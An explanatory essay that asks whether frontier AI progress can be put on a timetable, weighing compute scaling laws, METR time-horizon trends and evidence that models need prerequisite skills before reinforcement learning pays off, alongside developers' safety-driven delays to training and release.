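# Can AI progress be scheduled? Compute, readiness and the decision to release

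## What it means to put AI progress on a schedule

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had moved the start of its next large training run from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it would wait longer if its safety work had not come far enough by then, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

AI developers sign contracts for chips years ahead, investors expect a new model every few months, and forecasters predict the year when systems will gain abilities that none has yet. Whether these dates mean much depends on what causes the progress. If capability follows from spending, a developer can pick a date and pay to meet it. But if a gain has to wait for something else, such as a skill the model lacks or an idea nobody has had, money spent early may buy very little. The same doubt applies to safety work, where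 it affects the decision whether to train, use or release a model before that work is done.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of these models into stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has learned a lot but is not yet very useful as a product.

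Further training shapes what the base model does. The most important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training program rewards successful attempts, such as code that runs or a correct sum. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Then they build the model into a system with an interface, filters and tools. The company often uses the system internally first, which is called internal deployment and can include research on the model's successors. Release to customers or the public may come later or not at all.

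AI developers decide separately when to train a model, deploy it internally and release it. By the end of November 2026, Anthropic had postponed a pretraining run, the full internal deployment of one frontier model and the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report published by Global News.

Planners can rely on dates for only some of the stages. Pretraining is the most predictable, because its length is roughly the number of calculations the run needs divided by the number the chips can do in a day. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia chips for 90 to 100 days, based on leaked data that Transformer cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). Planners also have delivery dates for the chips, because suppliers provide them under contract. Anthropic rents capacity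 from SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion a month and told investors that it expected to receive the last of it in December 2026, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

A team can set a deadline for reinforcement learning and testing, but it cannot know in advance how many rounds the model will need before it passes. The dates can also move for reasons unrelated to the model's progress. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy while it hardened its research environments, as PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

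Commercial pressure to set a date is strongest at the last stage, release. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* quotes the company's draft prospectus as calling for a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. But this pressure doesn't make the dates reliable. In 2024 Anthropic promised a model named Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year" and then dropped the words from its website, as Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* noted. Outsiders can rarely check such dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for its pretraining run or will see the run begin.

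A developer knows fairly well when the inputs will arrive and has strong reasons to promise the output by a certain month, but the stages in between finish when the results are good enough.

### What the schedule would be a schedule of

"Progress" covers several quantities that can change at different rates. Compute refers to the chips developers use to train, test or operate models, and to the number of calculations run on those chips. Capability is what a model can do at its best, whether or not it should. Alignment is how reliably a model pursues what its developers and users intend, and the word also refers to research on improving that reliability. A model can become more capable without becoming better aligned, so a timetable for one can't be used for the other.

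The fourth term, loss, needs a little mathematics. A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. On text it has not seen before, researchers take the probability *q* that the model gave to each token that really came next, and average the negative logarithms:

loss = −(1/N) × (log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *q*ₙ)

where N is the number of tokens. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Another name for loss is log-perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published some of the company's figures in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and put GPT-4 at about 0.91. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, that is a perplexity of about 2.5: on average the model was about as unsure as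 someone choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

Loss matters to planners because they can forecast it from compute, using fitted formulas called scaling laws. But forecasting loss is not the same as forecasting capability. Pachocki grants, in a passage that Mint quoted in *Explained*, that step-by-step reasoning makes a model far more capable without changing its loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the published curve the same way in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining. Pachocki adds that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. A company could therefore reach its loss target on schedule without knowing which abilities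 the model had gained.

### What can hold progress up

Sometimes developers have too few resources. Josh You of Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had kept to the growth rate of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have needed about 10²⁷ calculations and at least 200,000 of those chips. Josh You told Transformer that this would likely have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. More data centres would relieve such a shortage. They take time to build, but their completion can be scheduled.

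Another obstacle is that a model may lack an ability that further training depends on. On Pachocki's account, GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation and became the basis of the original ChatGPT, but GPT-4 was the model that could make productive use of a chain of thought, working through a problem in written steps before answering. OpenAI then built further training around that ability, which led to modern reasoning models. If the account is right, the same training would have achieved little on GPT-3.5, however much OpenAI had spent on it. The order of events does not prove this, and showing it would require giving both base models the same reasoning training and comparing the results.

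The missing piece may also be an idea. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, from the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel observes that AI companies pay for practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or a spreadsheet, while people learn such things on the job. He takes the expense as a sign that the models lack a human-like way of learning. If so, somebody has to discover one, and nobody can say when that will happen. Pachocki, who is far more optimistic about current methods, also thinks that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He expects AI-driven research to find many of them, perhaps as soon as 2027.

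A rough way to tell these obstacles apart is to ask what doubling the budget would do. If chips are short, the extra money brings the gain forward once the chips arrive. If the model lacks a prerequisite, the money helps when it goes to the stage that supplies the prerequisite and is mostly wasted on the stage that needs it. If an idea is missing, the money pays for more people to look for it, which improves the odds of finding it in any given month but doesn't fix a date. Real cases mix these obstacles. OpenAI's loss fell steeply in 2026, and the company credited mainly long-term investment in research and compute, Free Press Journal reported. That explanation includes both chips and ideas, and one curve isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

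Anthropic pushed its next model to January because it had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training a new generation of models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This is a different sense of "not ready" from a shortage of money. Money does not explain the delay, since the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, according to its prospectus, as cited by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

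### Ready to learn and ready for release

Readiness to learn means that a model already has what a further stage of training needs in order to work. A developer can test for it by running that stage, and the result doesn't depend on anyone's tolerance for risk.

A model is ready for release when the evidence and safeguards for a stated use meet a standard set beforehand. Deciding whether it is ready depends partly on facts, such as whether tests found a dangerous behaviour, and partly on judgement about how much to trust the tests and how much risk to accept for that use. Two companies could have the same model and the same test results and disagree about release without either being wrong on the facts. Companies can also make this kind of judgement before training or internal deployment, and Amodei wants the law to require risk assessments at both points.

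A model can be ready for release but not for reasoning training, or the other way round, as two of OpenAI's older models illustrate. OpenAI judged GPT-3.5 fit for public use in ChatGPT, but on Pachocki's account it lacked what reasoning training needs. If that account is right, the GPT-4 base model was ready to learn to reason when its pretraining ended, though it was not yet ready for release because it still had to go through the training and testing that a release decision rests on.

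Finished models can also be in this position, held back over safety rather than for lack of capability. Anthropic completed the first Claude in the summer of 2022, about three months before ChatGPT appeared, but kept it back for more safety testing, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. In September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

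A company may, however, keep a model to itself for reasons other than a failed safety test. The research firm SemiAnalysis claimed in 2024 that the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had performed well and that Anthropic was using it in-house to improve a smaller model. Understanding AI, which relayed the claim, added that large models cost more to run, which is a plausible motive for not releasing it.

Waiting makes a model ready, in either sense, only if somebody uses the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the choices of the people who build AI change the probability of disaster, and rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds. On this view, the value of a delay depends on what people do during it.

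### Serial work and Amdahl's formula

Even when a project has everything it needs, some steps must happen in order. A team has to train a model before testing it, and run a test before repairing the faults it reveals. These steps are serial work, and extra people or machines do not shorten the sequence. Checking training examples is parallel work, because a thousand people can check a thousand examples at the same time.

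The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in the 1960s, and the formula that carries his name applies to any project. Let the whole job take one unit of time. Call the share of it that people or machines can do in parallel *p*, and suppose that extra resources make this share go *s* times faster. The parallel part now takes *p*/*s*. The serial part still takes 1 − *p*. The new total is the sum of the two, and the gain in speed is the old time divided by the new:

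speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a tenth of the work in a 100-week project is serial, so that *p* is 0.9. Ten times the resources cut the 90 parallel weeks to 9, and the project takes 19 weeks. A hundred times the resources bring it to 10.9 weeks, and a thousand times to 10.09. The first tenfold increase saves 81 weeks, the next about 8, and the third less than one. Because the serial work still takes 10 weeks, no budget can make the project more than ten times faster.

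The maximum speedup is 1/(1 − *p*), which changes greatly with small changes in the serial share. It is a hundredfold when 1 percent of the work is serial and little more than threefold when 30 percent is. Hardly anyone knows the serial share of a research programme that precisely, which is one reason informed people disagree so widely about how fast AI research could go.

The formula also holds the serial steps fixed, although they can change. A faster chip shortens a computation that can't be split up, and a better method may remove a step. But ten times the staff seldom do ten times the work, because they have to coordinate, so the real gain from adding staff is usually smaller than the formula gives.

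Anthropic raised Amdahl's law in a June 2026 paper on AI that helps build AI, while discussing bottlenecks that could slow progress, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. The worry is that if AI makes coding nearly instant, the steps it does not speed up will set the pace. A developer can also deliberately add a delay that more compute cannot shorten. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help make later ones more capable.

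### Three views of capability

On the compute view, capability rises steadily with the computing power behind a model, so enough spending will produce a given level of capability by a predictable date. On the prerequisite view, a model gains from a further stage of training only once it has what that stage needs, so the order of spending matters as much as the amount. On the discovery view, the most important gains depend on ideas or results that take time to find, and spending cannot determine when they will arrive.

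The compute view is common among people who run AI companies. In an essay from January 2026, which Glenn K. Lockwood excerpts on his website, Amodei wrote that behind the public's swings of mood there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Lockwood interprets this to mean that the scaling laws are jagged close up and smooth from a distance, in which case they would predict the year of an advance better than the month.

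The prerequisite view tends to come from people who train models and see what each new base model makes possible. Pachocki is close to this view, although he also tracks progress along a single loss curve and so partly shares the compute view. Critics of present methods, such as Patel, tend towards the discovery view. Patel still describes himself as "explosively bullish" in the long term, though moderately bearish in the short term.

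## The case that compute buys capability on a timetable

The oldest argument for the compute view comes from the history of AI research. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching through an enormous number of possible moves. The computer scientist Rich Sutton recalled in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that this dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had been trying to write human understanding of the game into their programs. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods which make use of computation are the most effective, "by a large margin".

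His explanation is that calculations keep getting exponentially cheaper, while researchers tend to plan projects as though their computers will never improve. If computing power stayed fixed, about the only way to improve a program would be to add human knowledge to it. But soon after a typical project ends, far more computation is available, and methods that can use it overtake the ones researchers tuned by hand.

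This argument is about which methods work best, and it gives no dates. To plan with it, a developer has to know how much improvement a given amount of compute produces.

### The formula for loss

Jared Kaplan, Amodei and other researchers at OpenAI gave an influential answer in their 2020 paper *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and found that loss fell as a power law when they increased model size, data or compute. In a power law, multiplying the input by ten always multiplies the output by the same number, whatever the starting point. Some of the trends held as the input grew by a factor of more than ten million.

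Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which put size and data into one formula:

loss = *E* + *a*/*M*ᵅ + *b*/*D*ᵝ

Here *M* is the number of parameters in the model (the numbers that training adjusts), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers find the other values by fitting the formula to the results of many runs. *E* is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited data.

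Suppose the floor is 1.8, the size term and the data term are each 0.1, and both exponents are 0.35. The loss is then 2.0. Training takes a number of calculations roughly proportional to *M* × *D*, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both the model and the data about 3.16 times larger. Each term shrinks to 0.1/3.16^0.35, or about 0.067, and the loss falls to 1.934. A hundred times the original compute brings it to 1.889, and a thousand times to 1.860. Every tenfold increase removes a third of whatever loss remains above the floor. (These are round numbers chosen for the arithmetic. Loss also depends on the text and on how the tokens are cut, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's figure of 0.91 for GPT-4.)

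A developer can also use the formula to decide how to divide a budget between model size and training data. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any increase into a bigger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow about equally, and their model Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used about the same compute. So the same budget could produce noticeably different results, depending on what the developer knew about dividing it.

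Hoffmann's team had estimated the best division in three ways, and the third, a formula, disagreed with the other two. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from the published plots and found that the published constants did not fit the data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the constants enough to bias the predictions. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that justifying them would have taken more than 600,000 experiments, when the team had probably run fewer than 500. After Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula, it agreed with the other two methods. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried further changes to the analysis and confirmed the original guidance. The shape of the law has held up well, but the constants a planner would need for a forecast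 took two years to correct.

### Forecasting GPT-4 from smaller models

The GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes how OpenAI used a scaling law to forecast the model's final loss before training finished. OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law plus a constant floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at its partial results, OpenAI used this curve to accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on some of the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data.

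OpenAI also tried to forecast GPT-4's coding skill on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests that check whether the model's code works. It predicted how often GPT-4 would pass using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one.

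Some results did not follow the trend from smaller models. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse at this than smaller ones, so the trend suggested GPT-4 would do badly, but it did very well. Small models are also little help in predicting an ability that appears only once loss has fallen to a particular level. OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss before training it, and could roughly predict its score on a skill that improves gradually. That is still impressive for a forecast across a factor of ten thousand in compute, even though OpenAI chose which forecasts to make and graded them itself.

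### The curve for reinforcement learning

If Mowshowitz is right that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 came after pretraining, the compute view also needs a scaling law for that later training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) looked for one through experiments at Meta that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour).

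They trained models on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems and kept back 1,000 of these for testing. Every 100 training steps, the model tried each test problem 16 times, and the share of correct answers gave its pass rate. A pass rate can't go above 1, so the team fitted an S-shaped curve with a ceiling:

pass rate = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀)/(1 + (*h*/*C*)ᵏ)

*C* is the compute used so far, *R*₀ is the pass rate at the start, and *A* is the ceiling. The model has made half of its total gain when *C* equals *h*, and *k* sets how steeply the curve rises. In the largest run *k* was about 1.7. With that value, doubling the compute from the halfway point brings the model to 76 percent of its total gain, and doubling it again brings it to 91 percent. At ten times the halfway compute the model has 98 percent of the gain, and more of the same training adds almost nothing.

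The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on a model with 8 billion parameters. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run and extended it over the second, and the later results followed it closely. The fitted ceiling was 0.645, and the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. The type of curve mattered, because a power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, the score of a model that solves every problem.

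This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but over a much shorter range than pretraining. The forecast extended to twice the compute covered by the data it was based on, and to nearly three times in a run on a larger model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the same curve and a simpler one. Extrapolations up to twice the compute were highly reliable in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning.

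The ceiling also depends on the method. In one comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise numbers in the model's final layer. If the fitted ceilings are right, extra compute would not have closed that gap under the old settings. Their starting method became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so more compute would have been wasted on it. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so developers can also raise the ceiling to some extent by using a bigger model. With a stable method, they can predict the rest of a run fairly well from its early part.

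### Trends that outlasted changes in method

Few customers care about a pass rate on held-out mathematics problems, but supporters of the compute view can also point to broad measures of capability. These have risen steadily since 2019, even as developers moved from plain pretraining to reasoning models and then to agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools.

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and has each agent attempt every task six times. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the time the humans took. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that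 take a human expert five hours, though the model usually finishes several times faster.

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In early 2026 the values looked like this, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file:

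| Model | Release | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon doubled but the 80 percent horizon hardly moved, so a timetable based on a few models depends on how much reliability the user wants. Over longer periods, METR finds very similar trends at both reliability levels.

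The wide intervals also show that METR was running out of hard tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its next capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities kept to the exponential trend. Models did less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful.

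When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Part of the smoothness on the chart also comes from the choice of unit, because equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for an AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

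On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, used the trend to predict a 50 percent horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend alone would have given somewhat less than 20. By 5 March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought her forecast much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Forecast dates depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Going from a horizon of 5 hours to one of 40 hours takes three doublings, which is 21 months at the seven-month rate and 12 months at a four-month rate.

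The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from results on many benchmarks, has also risen steadily. Epoch AI lists GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150 points and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that five points have gone with roughly one doubling of METR's 80 percent horizon. At that rate, 16 points a year means a doubling about every four months, close to the pace METR has reported. The agreement is partly circular, because the five-point rule comes from models METR had already measured, but it does show that the rise isn't limited to METR's tasks.

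### OpenAI's two dates

A company's prediction that a capability will arrive by a particular month is a more direct test of the compute view. In October 2025, OpenAI predicted AI systems with the research skills of an intern by September 2026 and systems that could do more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported at the time.

On 6 September 2026 the company announced that it had met the first date "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged the results. Over the previous six months, a human had to step in at least once on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

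In a follow-up report in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents finished the work on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), work that looked complete could contain mistakes that took people considerable time to correct.

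These are large gains in seven months, and OpenAI made them in a year when it also paused some of its training. But the rates are low for an intern meant to handle tasks of a few days. Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the company's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, compared with about nine minutes for Google's. Horizons estimated from the Epoch index are 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. One reason for the gap is that METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Another is that METR times people who are new to the task, while a specialist who knows the project may be up to ten times faster.

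OpenAI set the date, defined the goal and measured the result, so its success is weaker evidence than an outside test would be. The company also reports "strong progress" towards building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It describes this as a system that can advance deep learning and alignment research under human supervision. That goal is much harder to meet just by choosing a favourable definition, because the system would have to produce research results that other people can check.

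### The rising price of each step

Critics object that each further reduction in loss of the same size requires many times more compute. In the worked example above, the first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.066. Lowering it by the same amount again would take about fifty times more compute, and a third such reduction would take more than ten billion times more again, because by then the loss is almost at its floor. The curve for reinforcement learning also flattens. Khatri and colleagues show that it turns into a power law near its ceiling, so multiplying compute by a given factor removes only a fixed share of the remaining gap.

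Defenders accept the arithmetic but have two replies. First, compute has been multiplying too, because chips get cheaper per calculation, as Sutton expected, and because companies spend more. If compute grows by a constant factor every year, progress can be steady even though each gain takes far more compute than the last. Second, a small fall in loss can matter a great deal. By OpenAI's figures, the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only about 0.08.

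The first reply holds only while the growth in compute lasts. Suppose the next important gain needs a hundred times more compute than developers have today. They would get there in a little over three years if their compute grew fourfold a year, but would need more than eleven if growth slowed to 50 percent a year. A date taken from a scaling law therefore also depends on forecasts of investment, electricity supply and chip production, which may be harder to predict than the loss.

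### Whether spending caused the trend

The other main objection is that a steady trend does not show what caused it. While compute grew, the companies also hired more researchers, collected better data and found better methods. Anything that rose steadily between 2019 and 2026 would match METR's curve about as well as compute does.

Over 11 weeks in 2026, METR investigated the causes of faster progress at Anthropic by examining its internal test results, training compute and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch index, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of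 the acceleration by October 2026 to help from AI.

That result counts against the simplest version of the compute view, in which the pace of progress follows the pace of spending on training. It is compatible with a weaker version, because compute may still have produced the steady growth before the acceleration.

The estimate is also uncertain. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders can't easily check it, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam reports, find that faster growth in spending and other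 inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI.

AI assistance also uses compute. In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day, at the prices the company charges customers. OpenAI reports that the median researcher would trade 30 percent of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. A defender of the compute view could fairly say that money bought this acceleration too. But existing scaling laws relate results to training compute, and nobody has published a comparable law for compute used by research assistants. Comparing companies that had different amounts of compute at the same time would reveal more about the effect of money than another year of data from the same rising curve.

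## The case that a model must be prepared before it can gain more

Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had a much higher performance ceiling when they used a larger base model. Part of what the model gained from that training therefore depended on its pretraining. The prerequisite view generalizes this to every stage of training, so a developer who paid for a stage too early would get little for the money. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) describes how each stage depends on the one before. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, later training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply what it knows.

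The claim is easiest to examine in reinforcement learning, because simple arithmetic shows what happens when a model starts too early.

### Why rewards need an occasional success

If every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so:

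chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of producing at least one success to reward. If it succeeds 0.1 percent of the time, the chance is 1.6 percent. If its success rate is zero, the chance is zero for any number of attempts.

A developer can make up for a low *p* by running more attempts. Setting the formula equal to 0.8 and solving for *k* gives roughly 1.6/*p* when *p* is small. At 0.1 percent, an 80 percent chance of success takes about 1,600 attempts, roughly a hundred times as many as at 10 percent. Low readiness therefore raises the number of attempts needed, and only a *p* of zero rules out success. In a language model *p* is hardly ever exactly zero, because the model gives every token at least a tiny probability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in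 LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that even picking tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution, after an astronomical number of attempts. No developer could run that many, so a small enough *p* is effectively zero.

Long tasks push *p* down very quickly. Take a task of 100 steps and a model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time. It completes the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If better pretraining raises the figure to 95 percent per step, it succeeds about once in 170. A developer could get the same number of successes from the weaker model, but would need more than two hundred times as many attempts. (The calculation assumes that the model can't notice a mistake and go back, an ability that turns out to matter a great deal.)

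A task can also be too easy. GRPO, a common training method, compares each attempt with the average of its group, so a group in which every attempt succeeds teaches the model as little as one in which every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per group, a task the model solves 99.9 percent of the time produces both successes and failures in only 1.6 percent of groups, the same as a task it solves 0.1 percent of the time. The set of useful tasks lies between these extremes and changes as the model learns.

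### Two small models and a number puzzle

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two base models of the same size, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. The task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Training lasted 250 steps, with four attempts at each puzzle.

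Both models started with similar, low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60 percent and Llama at about 30 percent.

To find out why, the researchers looked for four habits in the models' written reasoning: checking intermediate results, backtracking out of an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four much more often than Llama. It also showed them more often than a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, which was more than twenty times larger than the first Llama but still rarely backtracked.

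This was only a correlation, so the team briefly trained Llama on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. They call this step priming. After the same reinforcement learning as before, Llama now matched or beat Qwen. When they primed it with empty reasoning, or with filler of the same length, it stayed at about 30 to 35 percent, so longer answers alone did not explain the gain. Surprisingly, examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones.

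Priming on Countdown puzzles might have taught Llama something useful only for Countdown, so the researchers also collected ordinary mathematical text from the web and sorted it into documents that contained the four habits and documents that mostly lacked them. Another model rewrote both sets in the same format, with 8.3 million tokens in each. Llama learned from reinforcement learning about as well as Qwen after further pretraining on the documents with the habits, but improved only a little after the same amount of pretraining on the other set.

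These experiments applied the same later training to a model with and without the supposed prerequisite, a comparison missing from OpenAI's account of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The result is strong evidence that prerequisites exist, though it comes from small models and one puzzle. Gandhi and colleagues expect other habits to matter in coding or creative writing.

The similar starting scores are a problem for anyone planning a training run, because the two models would have looked equally ready on a test of Countdown skill. The formula for *p* would not have revealed the difference either, because it includes how often a model succeeds but not how. Reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviour that appears in successful attempts, and Llama's few successes contained little worth amplifying.

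### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

On a stronger version of the prerequisite view, reinforcement learning adds no abilities and only makes a model better at using those it got in pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with the same models after reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks, and ran similar comparisons in coding and visual reasoning.

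With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 percent. As the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, with 128 attempts, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version.

Training can raise a model's score on a single attempt while lowering its score over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10 percent of attempts and problem B in 2 percent. Training raises A to 90 percent but lowers B to zero, because the model concentrates on the approach that earned rewards. With one attempt at each problem, the average score rises from 6 to 45 percent. With 128 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves A and has a 92 percent chance of solving B, for an average of about 96 percent.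 The trained model almost certainly solves A but never solves B, so it averages about 50 percent.

Guessing is unlikely to explain the base models' correct answers, although a model can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved in a set of school mathematics questions. Both models had answered 25 of them. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24, and the trained model for 23. Guessing is also unlikely in coding, where a program has to pass a series of tests.

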